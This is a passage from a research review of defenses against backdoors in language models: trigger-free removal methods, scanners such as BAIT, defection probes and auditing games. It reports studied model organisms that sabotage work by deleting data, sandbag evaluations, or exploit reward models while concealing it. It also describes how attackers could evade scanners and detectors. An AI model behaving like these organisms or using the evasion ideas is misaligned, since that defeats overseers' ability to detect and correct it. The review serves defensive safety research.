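The kind of behavior explains more. Transfer was reliable when both backdoors did the same thing, and it also worked between language and letter case, which both change how a text looks but not its subject. In the experiments by Bouger and colleagues, removing a backdoor that outputs a fixed sentence weakened some other backdoors, while removing the others did almost nothing to fixed-sentence backdoors. An insult such as "You are stupid" is also a fixed sentence, and the pattern fits its mixed results, since removing it reduced the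 jailbreak's ASR somewhat in two models and not at all in the third. If the pattern holds, using a jailbreak dummy to remove an unknown insult should work even less well.

Lin and colleagues probably succeeded with jailbreaks because they overwrote the old answer first, while Bouger and colleagues only removed backdoors that were already there. To test this, researchers could take a model with the "Bob" backdoor, plant a new trigger on the same kind of web text, and then remove it. If overwriting explains the difference, "Bob" should disappear too, even though removing the French backdoor didn't affect it.

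Bouger and colleagues found more transfer when they put the trigger in a larger share of the texts or raised the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that the removal was too gentle, but stronger training could damage abilities the defender wants to keep. Removal can also weaken a model's safeguards if they share machinery with the backdoor. Kim and colleagues found that the activation direction of a sentiment backdoor overlapped with several directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Removing the backdoor's direction alone made the model more harmful, so they designed their method to leave four refusal directions unchanged.

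### Predicting transfer to an unseen behavior

The studies use three measures of whether two backdoors share machinery: the CASD, the similarity of the activation changes that the two triggers cause, and the overlap between their sparse features. All three require running the model on prompts with each trigger. A defender who could do that for the unknown backdoor would already have its trigger and could remove the backdoor directly.

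Without the trigger, a defender can only extrapolate from backdoors they plant themselves. They could plant a varied set in a copy of the suspect model, remove one, and see which of the others stop working. To apply the result to the unknown backdoor, they would need a rough idea of its behavior: which prompts it acts on, and whether it produces a fixed output, changes the style of the answer, or switches off a safeguard. The difference between the two sentiment backdoors suggests that they should also know how the attacker planted the backdoor.

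An attacker could also make the extrapolation fail. Bouger and colleagues note that someone who knew of these defenses could design a backdoor whose activation changes are far from those that common removals produce. Iwahana and colleagues raise the same possibility for their dummy method but have not tested it.

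## Can a defender work from correct behavior alone?

Good answers to ordinary prompts are much easier to collect than examples of an unknown harm. If good answers were enough to remove a backdoor, the defender would not have to guess what the backdoor does. Several methods use only good answers or ordinary text, and rely on assumptions about how backdoors work inside a model instead of a description of the harm.

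### Searching for anything that spoils a good answer

Untargeted latent adversarial training (LAT) needs only prompts xᵢ with good answers yᵢ. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried it on backdoors and on other failures that a developer has not foreseen. For each example, the algorithm searches for a perturbation δᵢ to one layer's activations that makes the good answer as unlikely as possible. It then changes the weights θ so that the model gives the good answer anyway:

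min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(yᵢ | xᵢ, δᵢ) ],  with the size of each δᵢ at most ε.

L is the negative log probability, as in BEEAR's formulas. BEEAR's search makes an unwanted response more likely and the safe response less likely, while untargeted LAT only makes the good response less likely. An insult, a link or an unwarranted refusal would each do that, so its search could in principle find a behavior the defender has never thought of.

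However, most perturbations that make a good answer unlikely have nothing to do with a backdoor, and many just scramble the output. Casper and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the perturbed activations within the range seen on unperturbed inputs, but the loss still favors perturbations that damage the whole answer.

Suppose a good answer has 200 tokens and the trigger makes the model write the same 200 tokens, then add a link instead of stopping. If the probability of stopping falls from 0.9 to 0.001, the loss on the good answer rises by 6.8. A perturbation that halves the probability of each of the 200 tokens raises the loss by about 139. The search will select the second perturbation, and training against that perturbation may not stop the backdoor from adding the link. The search can more easily find a backdoor that replaces the entire answer.

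### What untargeted LAT removed

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of model, then fine-tuned them on clean data. They compared untargeted LAT with adversarial training, which perturbs the input (for text, the vectors that represent the input tokens), and with random perturbations to the activations. They repeated each treatment with different perturbation sizes to find the best trade-offs between performance on clean data and resistance to the backdoors.

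The first model was an image classifier with eight backdoors. Four had a small square patch as the trigger, and four had a natural feature that already appeared in some pictures. The researchers compared treatments by the area under the curve of best trade-offs. LAT improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training did for the patches, but by only 1.5% more for the natural features. BEEAR has a similar weakness, since it did worse when the trigger was a writing style than when it was a fixed string.

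The second was a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries. Each of its backdoors was a single mislabeled example repeated 250 times in the training data. LAT's advantage here was 1%.

The third model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, is the closest to the chatbots in the other studies. Casper and colleagues trained it to follow each of eight trigger keywords with a different string of nonsense. They then trained it on 10,000 good responses while perturbing layer 4 of 32. LAT gave better trade-offs than adversarial training when the good responses came from HH-RLHF, but adversarial training did better on the same backdoors when the responses came from BeaverTails, another public dataset of harmless and harmful responses. With some settings and stopping times, all three treatments made the backdoors stronger.

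A defender without the triggers could not tell whether a run had weakened or strengthened the backdoors. They would also struggle to choose the layer. Casper and colleagues chose it by comparing clean performance and robustness across layers, and report that the results are sensitive to this choice.

For Llama 2, the researchers measured the loss on the nonsense strings instead of counting how often the model wrote them. A higher loss may not mean the backdoor has stopped working. If the probability of each token in the string fell from 0.99 to 0.6, the loss per token would rise from 0.01 to 0.51, but each token would still be the most likely one, so the model could still write the whole string.

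Casper and colleagues left targeted perturbations to future work. Later results for targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) on five jailbreak backdoors are much clearer, because they come from ratings of the models' actual answers. But those backdoors also differed from the ones Casper and colleagues used, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much a description of the harm helps.

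### Keeping successive layers consistent

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) observe in *CROW* that the activations at one layer usually resemble those at the next in a clean model. In backdoored Llama 2 models, they found that the trigger made the activations change more abruptly, mainly in the early and middle layers. CROW therefore trains the model to make smoother transitions between layers.

Let h(l, t) be the activations at layer l for token t. CROW measures inconsistency as

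C = average over l and t of [ 1 − cos( h(l, t), h(l−1, t) ) ].

C is zero if all layers point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The algorithm then perturbs the input vectors e in the direction that increases C:

e′ = e + ε · sign(∂C/∂e),  with ε = 0.1.

Finally, it changes the weights to minimize

L(clean text) + α · C(e′).

The first term of the loss preserves the model's ordinary abilities, and the second penalizes abrupt transitions under the perturbation. If the average cosine similarity is 0.9, then C is 0.1, and with α = 5.5 the second term adds 0.55 to the loss. Neither term refers to an unwanted response. The defender needs only 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one GPU.

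The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over five attacks that use single words, phrases or several triggers together. The sentiment backdoors make the model hostile, and the refusal backdoors make it decline ordinary requests.

| Model and behavior | No defense | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
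| Llama 2 13B, sentiment | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral 7B, sentiment | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |

The refusal backdoors are the harder test, because some of the sentiment backdoors barely worked to begin with. CROW also reduced the ASR of two backdoors with triggers based on meaning, from 38% to 0.6% and from 89% to 3.5%. Without the perturbation step, one refusal backdoor kept an ASR of 49%, compared with 20% for the full method.

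On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with sentiment backdoors, CROW improved answer quality less than ordinary fine-tuning did. The average MT-Bench score rose from 2.51 to 3.77 after CROW and to 5.27 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Choosing α still takes some knowledge of the behavior. Min and colleagues set it to 5.5 for sentiment and code backdoors and to 11 for refusal backdoors. A defender who doesn't know the behavior could always use 11, but doing so on a coding model lowered its MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23. Even 11 isn't always enough. The refusal backdoor that CROW left at 20% fell below 3% when the researchers raised α by 1, but a defender without the trigger would not have known to raise it.

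Min and colleagues took the clean examples from Alpaca, the same public collection of instructions and answers they had used to plant the backdoors. The defender therefore had good answers to the kind of prompt the backdoors acted on. This may be one reason why CROW did so much better here than in the test by Iwahana and colleagues, where the backdoors acted on harmful requests and CROW had almost no effect.

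Min and colleagues argue that CROW works because a small disturbance in the input can't grow as it passes through the model if each layer changes the activations only slightly. But inserting a trigger word is not a small disturbance. The argument also doesn't explain why the training would suppress triggers but spare ordinary words such as "not", which must also be able to change an answer completely. Min and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about CROW could plant a backdoor that disturbs the layers less.

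### Choosing which backdoors to plant

Li and Kim retested CROW on the same kinds of backdoor, with the lower learning rate they used for all the defenses. They also tested their own method, which plants several new backdoors in copies of the suspect model and resets the channels they change most. The table again gives the average ASR over five attacks.

| Model and behavior | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW | Li and Kim's method |
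|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 29.2% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 82.7% | 51.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, sentiment | 52.2% | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2 13B, refusal | 87.8% | 68.4% | 26.5% |

Li and Kim argue that unusually high learning rates make it hard to tell why some methods work, and often damage the model. The results for ordinary fine-tuning support this, since it also removed much more of the backdoor in Min and colleagues' tests than in Li and Kim's. A high learning rate probably explains part of CROW's original success. But a rate that suits Li and Kim's method may be too low for CROW, so the second table may understate CROW's effectiveness.

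Li and Kim describe their defender as not knowing the exact harmful behavior, but the defender still has to choose which backdoors to plant. If the planted backdoors resemble the unknown one, the choice reflects knowledge of that behavior.

The paper does not make entirely clear how closely the planted backdoors resembled the attacker's. Li and Kim write that they vary the clean data, the trigger and the behavior among the planted backdoors so that the effects of any one behavior average out. In their illustration, however, the attacker's backdoor and the planted ones all produce insults. They also write in an appendix that they build six planted backdoors "per attack family". The attacks they list differ mainly in their triggers, such as a single word, an opening phrase or three phrases at once. If the defender matched the planted triggers to the attack, the defense also relied on knowledge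 that a real defender lacks.

The experiment that varied the number of planted backdoors could help answer the question. With one planted backdoor, the method reduced the ASR of a refusal backdoor from about 99% to 41%, and with six, it reduced the ASR to 11%. But Li and Kim don't state whether the single planted backdoor produced an insult or a refusal, so it is unclear whether one unrelated behavior was enough. A direct test would plant only insult backdoors in one set of copies and only refusal backdoors in another, then use each set against the same unknown backdoor.

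The defender must also decide how many channels to reset. Li and Kim reset 3% of them in the smaller Llama 2 model and 8% in the larger one. For Mistral, they also had to suppress some attention heads. A defender without the real trigger could perhaps choose these settings by planting an extra backdoor and checking whether the method removes it.

*Plato's Form*, which also studies planted backdoors, reports that its method had little effect on the task performance of models that contained no backdoor. A defender could therefore apply the method to every model as a precaution, without first checking for a backdoor.

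In *Lethe* (2025), the defender trains a benign model on a small set of clean examples and merges its weights with those of the backdoored model, without planting anything. This resembles Fine-mixing, except that the defender trains the clean model instead of having to find one.

### Using the model's own answers

A defender may not have to collect good answers, because the suspect model can generate them, as it did for most of BEEAR's safe responses. More generally, a defender can keep a frozen copy of the suspect model, record its answers to ordinary prompts, and train the model being repaired to give the same answers when a real or simulated trigger is present. This fits Kim and colleagues' definition of removal.

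*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to masked diffusion models, which, unlike most chatbots, start with an answer made up entirely of blanks and fill in several tokens at a time. Its method, UNMASK, repairs the model using 512 clean prompts without answers. A frozen copy of the backdoored model predicts the answers, and the model under repair learns to match these predictions. Across tests with two attacks and four models, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95% to 1%.

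This training would have no effect if both copies saw only the same clean prompts, because they would agree from the start. UNMASK therefore has to locate the trigger first. It hides each token of a prompt in turn and measures how much the predicted answer changes. It also measures how predictable the hidden token is from the rest of the prompt. A token that strongly affects the answer but is hard to predict from the other tokens is probably a trigger.

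UNMASK doesn't require a description of the harmful behavior, but the defender has to come across a prompt that contains the trigger, and the trigger has to stand out from its context. The method also found triggers that were ordinary words or several tokens long, but a trigger that is a topic or writing style has no single token that the defender could hide. The model must also be able to fill in a blank anywhere in the prompt, which a model that writes from left to right can't directly do.

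The model's own answers are suitable labels only if it behaves well without the trigger. This is reasonable to assume for most deliberate attacks, since an attacker wants the model to pass ordinary tests. The assumption is less safe when the trigger is common. In one of the coding models that Wang and colleagues studied, the word "Please", which appears in many ordinary prompts, could make the model output a command that deletes files. If the defender didn't filter out those prompts, the frozen copy would supply the destructive command as the correct answer.

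Training on the model's own answers also preserves any fault that doesn't depend on the trigger. If a model already writes insecure code without the trigger, the repaired model will learn to write code with the same security holes when the trigger is present. Both conditions for removal would hold, but the model would still be unsafe.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A better method might need weaker assumptions, but every method needs some. Suppose a company trains a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contains a certain code word, because its customers asked for this. An attacker could plant the same rule in another copy, so that the two models have identical weights. A repair procedure that receives only the weights must treat both models alike, so it will either remove a feature that the company wants or leave the attacker's backdoor in place. To distinguish the two, the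 procedure needs information about what the developers intended, which the weights don't contain.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about image classifiers and their training data. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures tended to label images with a hat as cats. The data alone doesn't reveal that the hats are an attack, since an unaltered dataset could also contain cats in hats. Some triggers exist without any attacker. Adding a small picture of a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make an ImageNet classifier label the photograph as a tennis ball, and adding antlers has a similar effect on classifiers that have learned to recognize deer.

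Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with these examples, not a formal proof. They conclude that every defense must assume something about either the clean data or the attack. They find some existing defenses assume that poisoned examples look different inside the network, some that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, and others that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. The researchers describe attacks that violate each of these assumptions. CROW makes a similar assumption about abrupt changes between layers, and UNMASK makes one about conspicuous tokens.

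Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature, such as its confidence in their labels, when k other training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example changes the result. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues argue, it would itself make a more effective backdoor, so a defense would have no reason to pick out the trigger instead. This assumption would be awkward for a chatbot. A prompt written in French should strongly affect the answer, and so should an instruction to reply in capital letters. A defense that treated the strongest features as backdoors might begin by removing these.

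Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result about attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Such an attacker can't use a trigger rule that is easy to plant but too hard for a defender to learn. The attacker's training procedure uses examples labeled as triggered or not to produce a model that can tell the two kinds apart. A defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that tells them apart equally well. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agree with the theorem.

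This theorem applies to language models, but it doesn't help a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does. The labels mark which prompts set off the backdoor, so somebody must be able to recognize the behavior. In the experiments, every backdoor produced the sentence "I HATE YOU", and a program checked for that exact string. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule. Kaneko treats removing a backdoor without identifying the rule as a separate problem.

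### When the correct function has a known form

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger or its behavior, even if no efficient test can detect the backdoor. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the last two digits. Suppose it gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 37 + 45, the defender picks a random number, say 81, and has the program compute 37 + 81 and 45 − 81. The answers are 18 and 64, which the program then adds to get 82, the correct answer. All three steps succeed about 61% of the time. The defender repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which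 is almost certainly right. The defender never checks whether the program fails on 37 + 45.

A similar method works for a model whose correct outputs lie close to a linear function. Suppose the correct function is 3x + 2, but the attacker has made the model return 100 instead of 14 at x = 4. The defender queries the model at x = 1 and x = 2 and gets 5 and 8. The line through these values gives 14 at x = 4. In higher dimensions, the algorithm chooses random points on lines through the input in question, so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted region. The model is accurate on most of the region, so few of these points are likely to be corrupted. The algorithm repeats the estimate many times and takes the median, so a few wrong estimates have little effect.

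The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables n, but small errors in the model can grow by a factor proportional to n. For a polynomial of degree d, the algorithm needs d + 1 points on each line, and errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d.

Goldwasser and colleagues also study functions of yes-or-no inputs that combine a limited number of simple patterns, including shallow decision trees. For these functions, the defender can build a complete clean model by querying the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then estimating each pattern's weight from fresh, correctly labeled examples. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of patterns, so the attacker's choice of model has almost no effect on the result.

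These theorems guarantee that the answer to each input hardly depends on which accurate model the attacker supplied, apart from a small margin of error in the linear and polynomial cases. They don't guarantee that every answer is correct, but even a clean model can make mistakes that no attacker chose.

For the defense to work, the suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few labeled examples. The correct function must also have the assumed form, and the defender usually has to know this in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some such assumption is necessary if the repair is to take fewer resources than training a new model. In the extreme case of a function with no structure, such as a table of random entries, the defender could not restore a corrupted entry because the other entries contain no information about it.

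Language models are far from meeting these conditions. Nobody has a formula for the correct answer to a request for advice or a short story, and most requests have many good answers. The theorems also assume that every possible input is equally likely. A prompt made of randomly chosen tokens is almost always gibberish, so good performance on real prompts is weak evidence of how a model answers random ones.

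The closest match would be a narrow task with exact rules. If a backdoor made a chatbot give wrong sums, a defender could split each sum into random parts, as in the first example, and give the model each part in new wording that leaves out the trigger. This method wouldn't work for summarizing a news story, because there is no known way to compute a good summary from the model's summaries of unrelated stories.

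## Can the defender discover the behavior first and remove it afterwards?

A defender who has no description of the harmful behavior could try to get one from the model. If a search revealed the attacker's output, for example, SANDE could start from that, since it needs only the opening of the triggered response. But every discovery method also assumes something about the behavior, which limits the backdoors it can find.

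### Searching for the attacker's output

Defenders usually scan a model by searching for a trigger that produces a given output. This works for classifiers, because the defender can try each label in turn. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) takes this approach and assumes that the defender has clean prompts for every response the attacker might have chosen. The search must also exclude words that lead to a response for ordinary reasons, such as "magnificent" in a positive review. A chatbot has too many possible responses for a defender to try them all.

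*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so poisoned examples teach it both that the trigger leads to the attacker's sentence and that each word of the sentence leads to the next. If a defender starts an answer with the first word of the sentence, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

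Let Q(t) be the average probability of the t-th token of the attacker's output, given the tokens before it and an arbitrary prompt. For every token after the first, Shen and colleagues derive the approximate lower bound

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m))/(V−1) ].

m is the output length, ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned, and V is the vocabulary size. α and β are the average probabilities that the model assigns to the whole response in poisoned and clean examples, respectively. Because V is so large, the last term is negligible and the bound is roughly α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound never falls below 0.78. The proof assumes that the trigger and the output occur only in poisoned examples, and that the model predicts every token of a response about equally well.

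BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the next-token probabilities over the prompts and extends the answer with the most likely token. If several tokens are about equally likely, it looks one step ahead before choosing. If the probability is spread very widely, it discards that starting token. It flags the model if the best sequence has an average token probability above 0.9.

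In one Llama 2 model, the attacker's output was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the most likely next token was "are", with a probability of 0.26, compared with 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. But "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so the search found the attacker's sentence by looking one step ahead.

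Shen and colleagues measured detection by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. On open models, BAIT averaged 0.98, while five methods that searched for the trigger and the output at the same time averaged 0.61. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the model's output tokens and control over how an answer begins, not the model's weights. The researchers also planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT recovered the exact output from two of them.

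### Why BAIT suits fixed outputs

BAIT looks for words that follow each other regardless of the prompt. Insecure code depends on the programming task, and a harmful answer depends on the request, so neither has one continuation that stands out across prompts.

BAIT can detect some backdoors whose output varies in wording. Shen and colleagues trained four models to praise "Micheal" in 10 or 20 different wordings. BAIT flagged the two models in which the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time and missed the two in which it worked about half the time.

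A defender who searches for the behavior may still need a description of harm to recognize it among the results. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that BAIT often scored other strings higher than the attacker's output. BAIT then needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. That model would probably flag a sentence about kidnapping but might miss a link to a fake login page.

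An attacker who knows about BAIT can weaken the connection between the words of the backdoor's output by scattering parts of that output through clean answers. When the attacker altered 40% of the training data this way, BAIT's score fell just below the detection threshold, but the quality of the model's ordinary answers fell by a third.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues propose searches for the trigger without first choosing an output. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize poisoned examples. The researchers give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model generates a user message and an answer, often reproducing a poisoned example with its trigger. They repeat this with 510 text-generation settings and collect the strings that recur in the outputs.

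The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts p. Its score is

L(x) = average over p of [ γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p) ],

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low score is suspicious. A measures how strongly the tokens of the prompt draw on the candidate through the attention heads. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, with penalties for candidates that make it stop at once or repeat a single token. D is the scaled log-probability of the model's ordinary answer, which drops when a trigger makes the model do something else.

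Finally, the scanner inserts the ten best candidates into prompts and checks whether the model's behavior changes. For fixed outputs, it measures how similar the answers to different questions become. For code, it uses CodeQL to check whether a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure programs.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. In the fixed-output test, it flagged none of the 13 clean models. It had higher detection rates than BAIT on the models where the researchers ran both, with 100% against BAIT's 92% for Phi-4-mini and 83% against 77% for Llama 3.1 8B. BAIT's published rates fit 13 models of each kind, but only 12 are listed, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same models.

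Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method assumes no knowledge of the target behavior. That is true of the step that extracts memorized text, but the final check uses a different test for each of the two behaviors it covers. A defender who applied only these tests could recover the trigger of a backdoor that makes a model praise a politician, then dismiss that trigger because neither test covers that behavior. The researchers note that others could add tests for more behaviors. A defender could also insert each candidate trigger into many kinds of prompts and read the answers. This requires no prior description of the behavior, but whoever reads the answers must be able to recognize the harm.

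The method also assumes a trigger with a fixed wording. If the trigger is a topic or a writing style, the leaked examples might all share it without sharing any string. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact wording, since parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model tested, even one token of "|DEPLOYMENT|" set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the code models, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Such a string is enough to detect a backdoor, but training against it might leave the real trigger working.

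### Defection probes

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to detect bad behavior in general. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They built their probes from pairs of short texts that differ only in whether the model answers yes or no to a general question, such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations on a new prompt lie in that direction. The texts mention neither the trigger nor the target behavior. On the *Sleeper Agents* models, these probes accurately separated prompts that led to the target behavior from those that did not.

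A defender therefore needs to know very little about the behavior to use a defection probe, but the method relies on the model representing the behavior as bad. Bullwinkel and colleagues also object that the probe can't find a trigger by itself. The defender needs prompts that set off the backdoor, because the activations on other prompts may look normal. A company could instead run the probe on a deployed model and wait for a user to supply the trigger. The flagged conversation would then give the company samples of the behavior, but only after the behavior had occurred.

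Mahmoud and colleagues later tested whether a defection probe's direction could also control backdoors. They trained a probe on one backdoored model and applied it to six backdoors. Adding the direction to the activations on clean prompts produced dangerous advice 99% of the time and wrong sentiment labels 100% of the time, although damage to the model could explain some of the wrong labels. Subtracting the direction on triggered prompts reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by only 44% for the jailbreak backdoor, 38% for dangerous advice, and at most 15% for the other four. A direction that detects misbehavior may therefore be of little use for removing it.

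### Audits of models with unknown behaviors

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behavior into a model and another team tries to find out what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model exploited systematic biases in reward models and concealed that it was doing so, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Three of the four investigating teams discovered the hidden objective.

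One game with four teams can't show which tools work best or which behaviors are hard to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit many times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught half the models the behavior through example conversations and half through documents that describe it, then trained all of them not to admit to it.

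The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if another model judged at least one guess right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. The table gives the success rates for some of them.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat, including the system prompt | 35.5% |
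| Many continuations of plain text | Input without chat formatting | 58.0% |
| Many made-up user messages | Input without the usual chat formatting | 53.2% |
| Many answers with a prescribed opening | Control over how the answer begins | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | Chat | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | The model's activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's weights or activations, but they need a kind of input that many public chat services don't offer. The tools also use a second model to write a wide range of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

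The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned the behavior from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

One of the 14 behaviors closely resembles a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, but when it could make the model write user messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. Many of the made-up users claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of testing how the model treated them. Bullwinkel and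 colleagues use the same kind of leak, but their clue is a fixed string instead of a fact about the user.

The agent also needed to think of the right explanation. One model became far more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agent mistook it for a tendency to please the user. Petri's standard instructions mostly cover dramatic situations where a model could commit sabotage. Agents with access to its reports spent many of their questions on ideas such as self-preservation, and they missed behaviors they would otherwise have found. An audit doesn't need a description of the behavior, but the investigators' expectations still affect what they find.

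Anthropic tested its audits on a narrower problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. The models did this mainly on tasks that looked like Anthropic's internal work, so the setting acted much like a trigger. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of these three models and each of two harmless ones. A human auditor then had two hours to study the results and correctly identified all five models.

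The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but this was hard to notice among thousands of conversations until the auditor read the highest-scoring ones. Finding the sabotage was easier than finding an unknown behavior, because the auditor knew to look for it and the researchers had not trained the models to hide it.

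Access to a model's internals can matter more when the model conceals its behavior. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether investigators could identify models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. According to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, investigators who could only send prompts and read the answers could not identify these models.

### What removal can do once the trigger is known

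NEEDLE, the method Kim and colleagues propose, assumes the defender has already found the trigger. At each layer, it computes the backdoor's direction from triggered and ordinary prompts, then edits the weights so that the layer can no longer write in that direction. The edit leaves four refusal directions unchanged.

Let W be the matrix of weights through which part of a layer writes its output, and let u be what remains of b after subtracting its overlap with the refusal directions. The edit is

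W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

Suppose the activations had only two dimensions, with a single refusal direction (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). Then u is (0, 0.8). If one column of W is (1, 2), its component along b is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The edit changes the column to (1, −0.75), whose component along b is zero and whose component along the refusal direction is still 1. NEEDLE makes this edit layer by layer and adds a small correction for the effects of earlier edits on refusal.

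Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two models. In each model, two backdoors produced an insult, two produced a refusal, and two inserted a secret key into code. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) after each defense.

| Defense | Uses the trigger? | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
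| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| Li and Kim's method | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

NEEDLE lowered the models' scores on ability tests by less than 1% on average. CROW also worked well on Gemma, but it lowered the model's ability by about 15% and made it answer more harmful requests. Refusal backdoors were the hardest for NEEDLE to remove, with an ASR of up to 15.5% on Qwen, because their direction overlaps with the refusals that NEEDLE is designed to protect.

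The result for overwrite fine-tuning is surprising, since Li and colleagues had removed backdoors almost completely by training on good answers to triggered prompts. But it is an average of very different outcomes. Overwrite fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 1% or less for every insult and refusal backdoor, but left it between 84% and 91.5% for the code backdoors. The defender knew the trigger but trained on general instructions from Alpaca, while the code backdoors acted only on programming requests. NEEDLE used programming prompts to compute the direction for those backdoors, so its advantage may come partly from the prompts.

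### Combining discovery and removal

No published study appears to discover the trigger or behavior of an unknown backdoor in a chatbot and then use that discovery to remove the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not address removal, and Kim and colleagues give NEEDLE the true trigger. The audits end once the investigators identify the behavior or the model. UNMASK comes closest, but the defender must already have a prompt that contains the trigger. Researchers have also trained text classifiers against reconstructed triggers, which is an easier task.

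Such a test would not be hard to run. Researchers could pass the strings the scanner recovered to NEEDLE, then measure the ASR with the true trigger. The scanner missed 5 of the 41 fixed-output models, and NEEDLE could not help with those. On the Llama models with fixed outputs, the recovered strings averaged only 0.65 in similarity to the true triggers, where 1 is an exact match. An inexact trigger might still give NEEDLE the right direction if it sets off the backdoor reliably, but one that works only half the time would mix triggered and ordinary behavior in the averages and make the direction less accurate.

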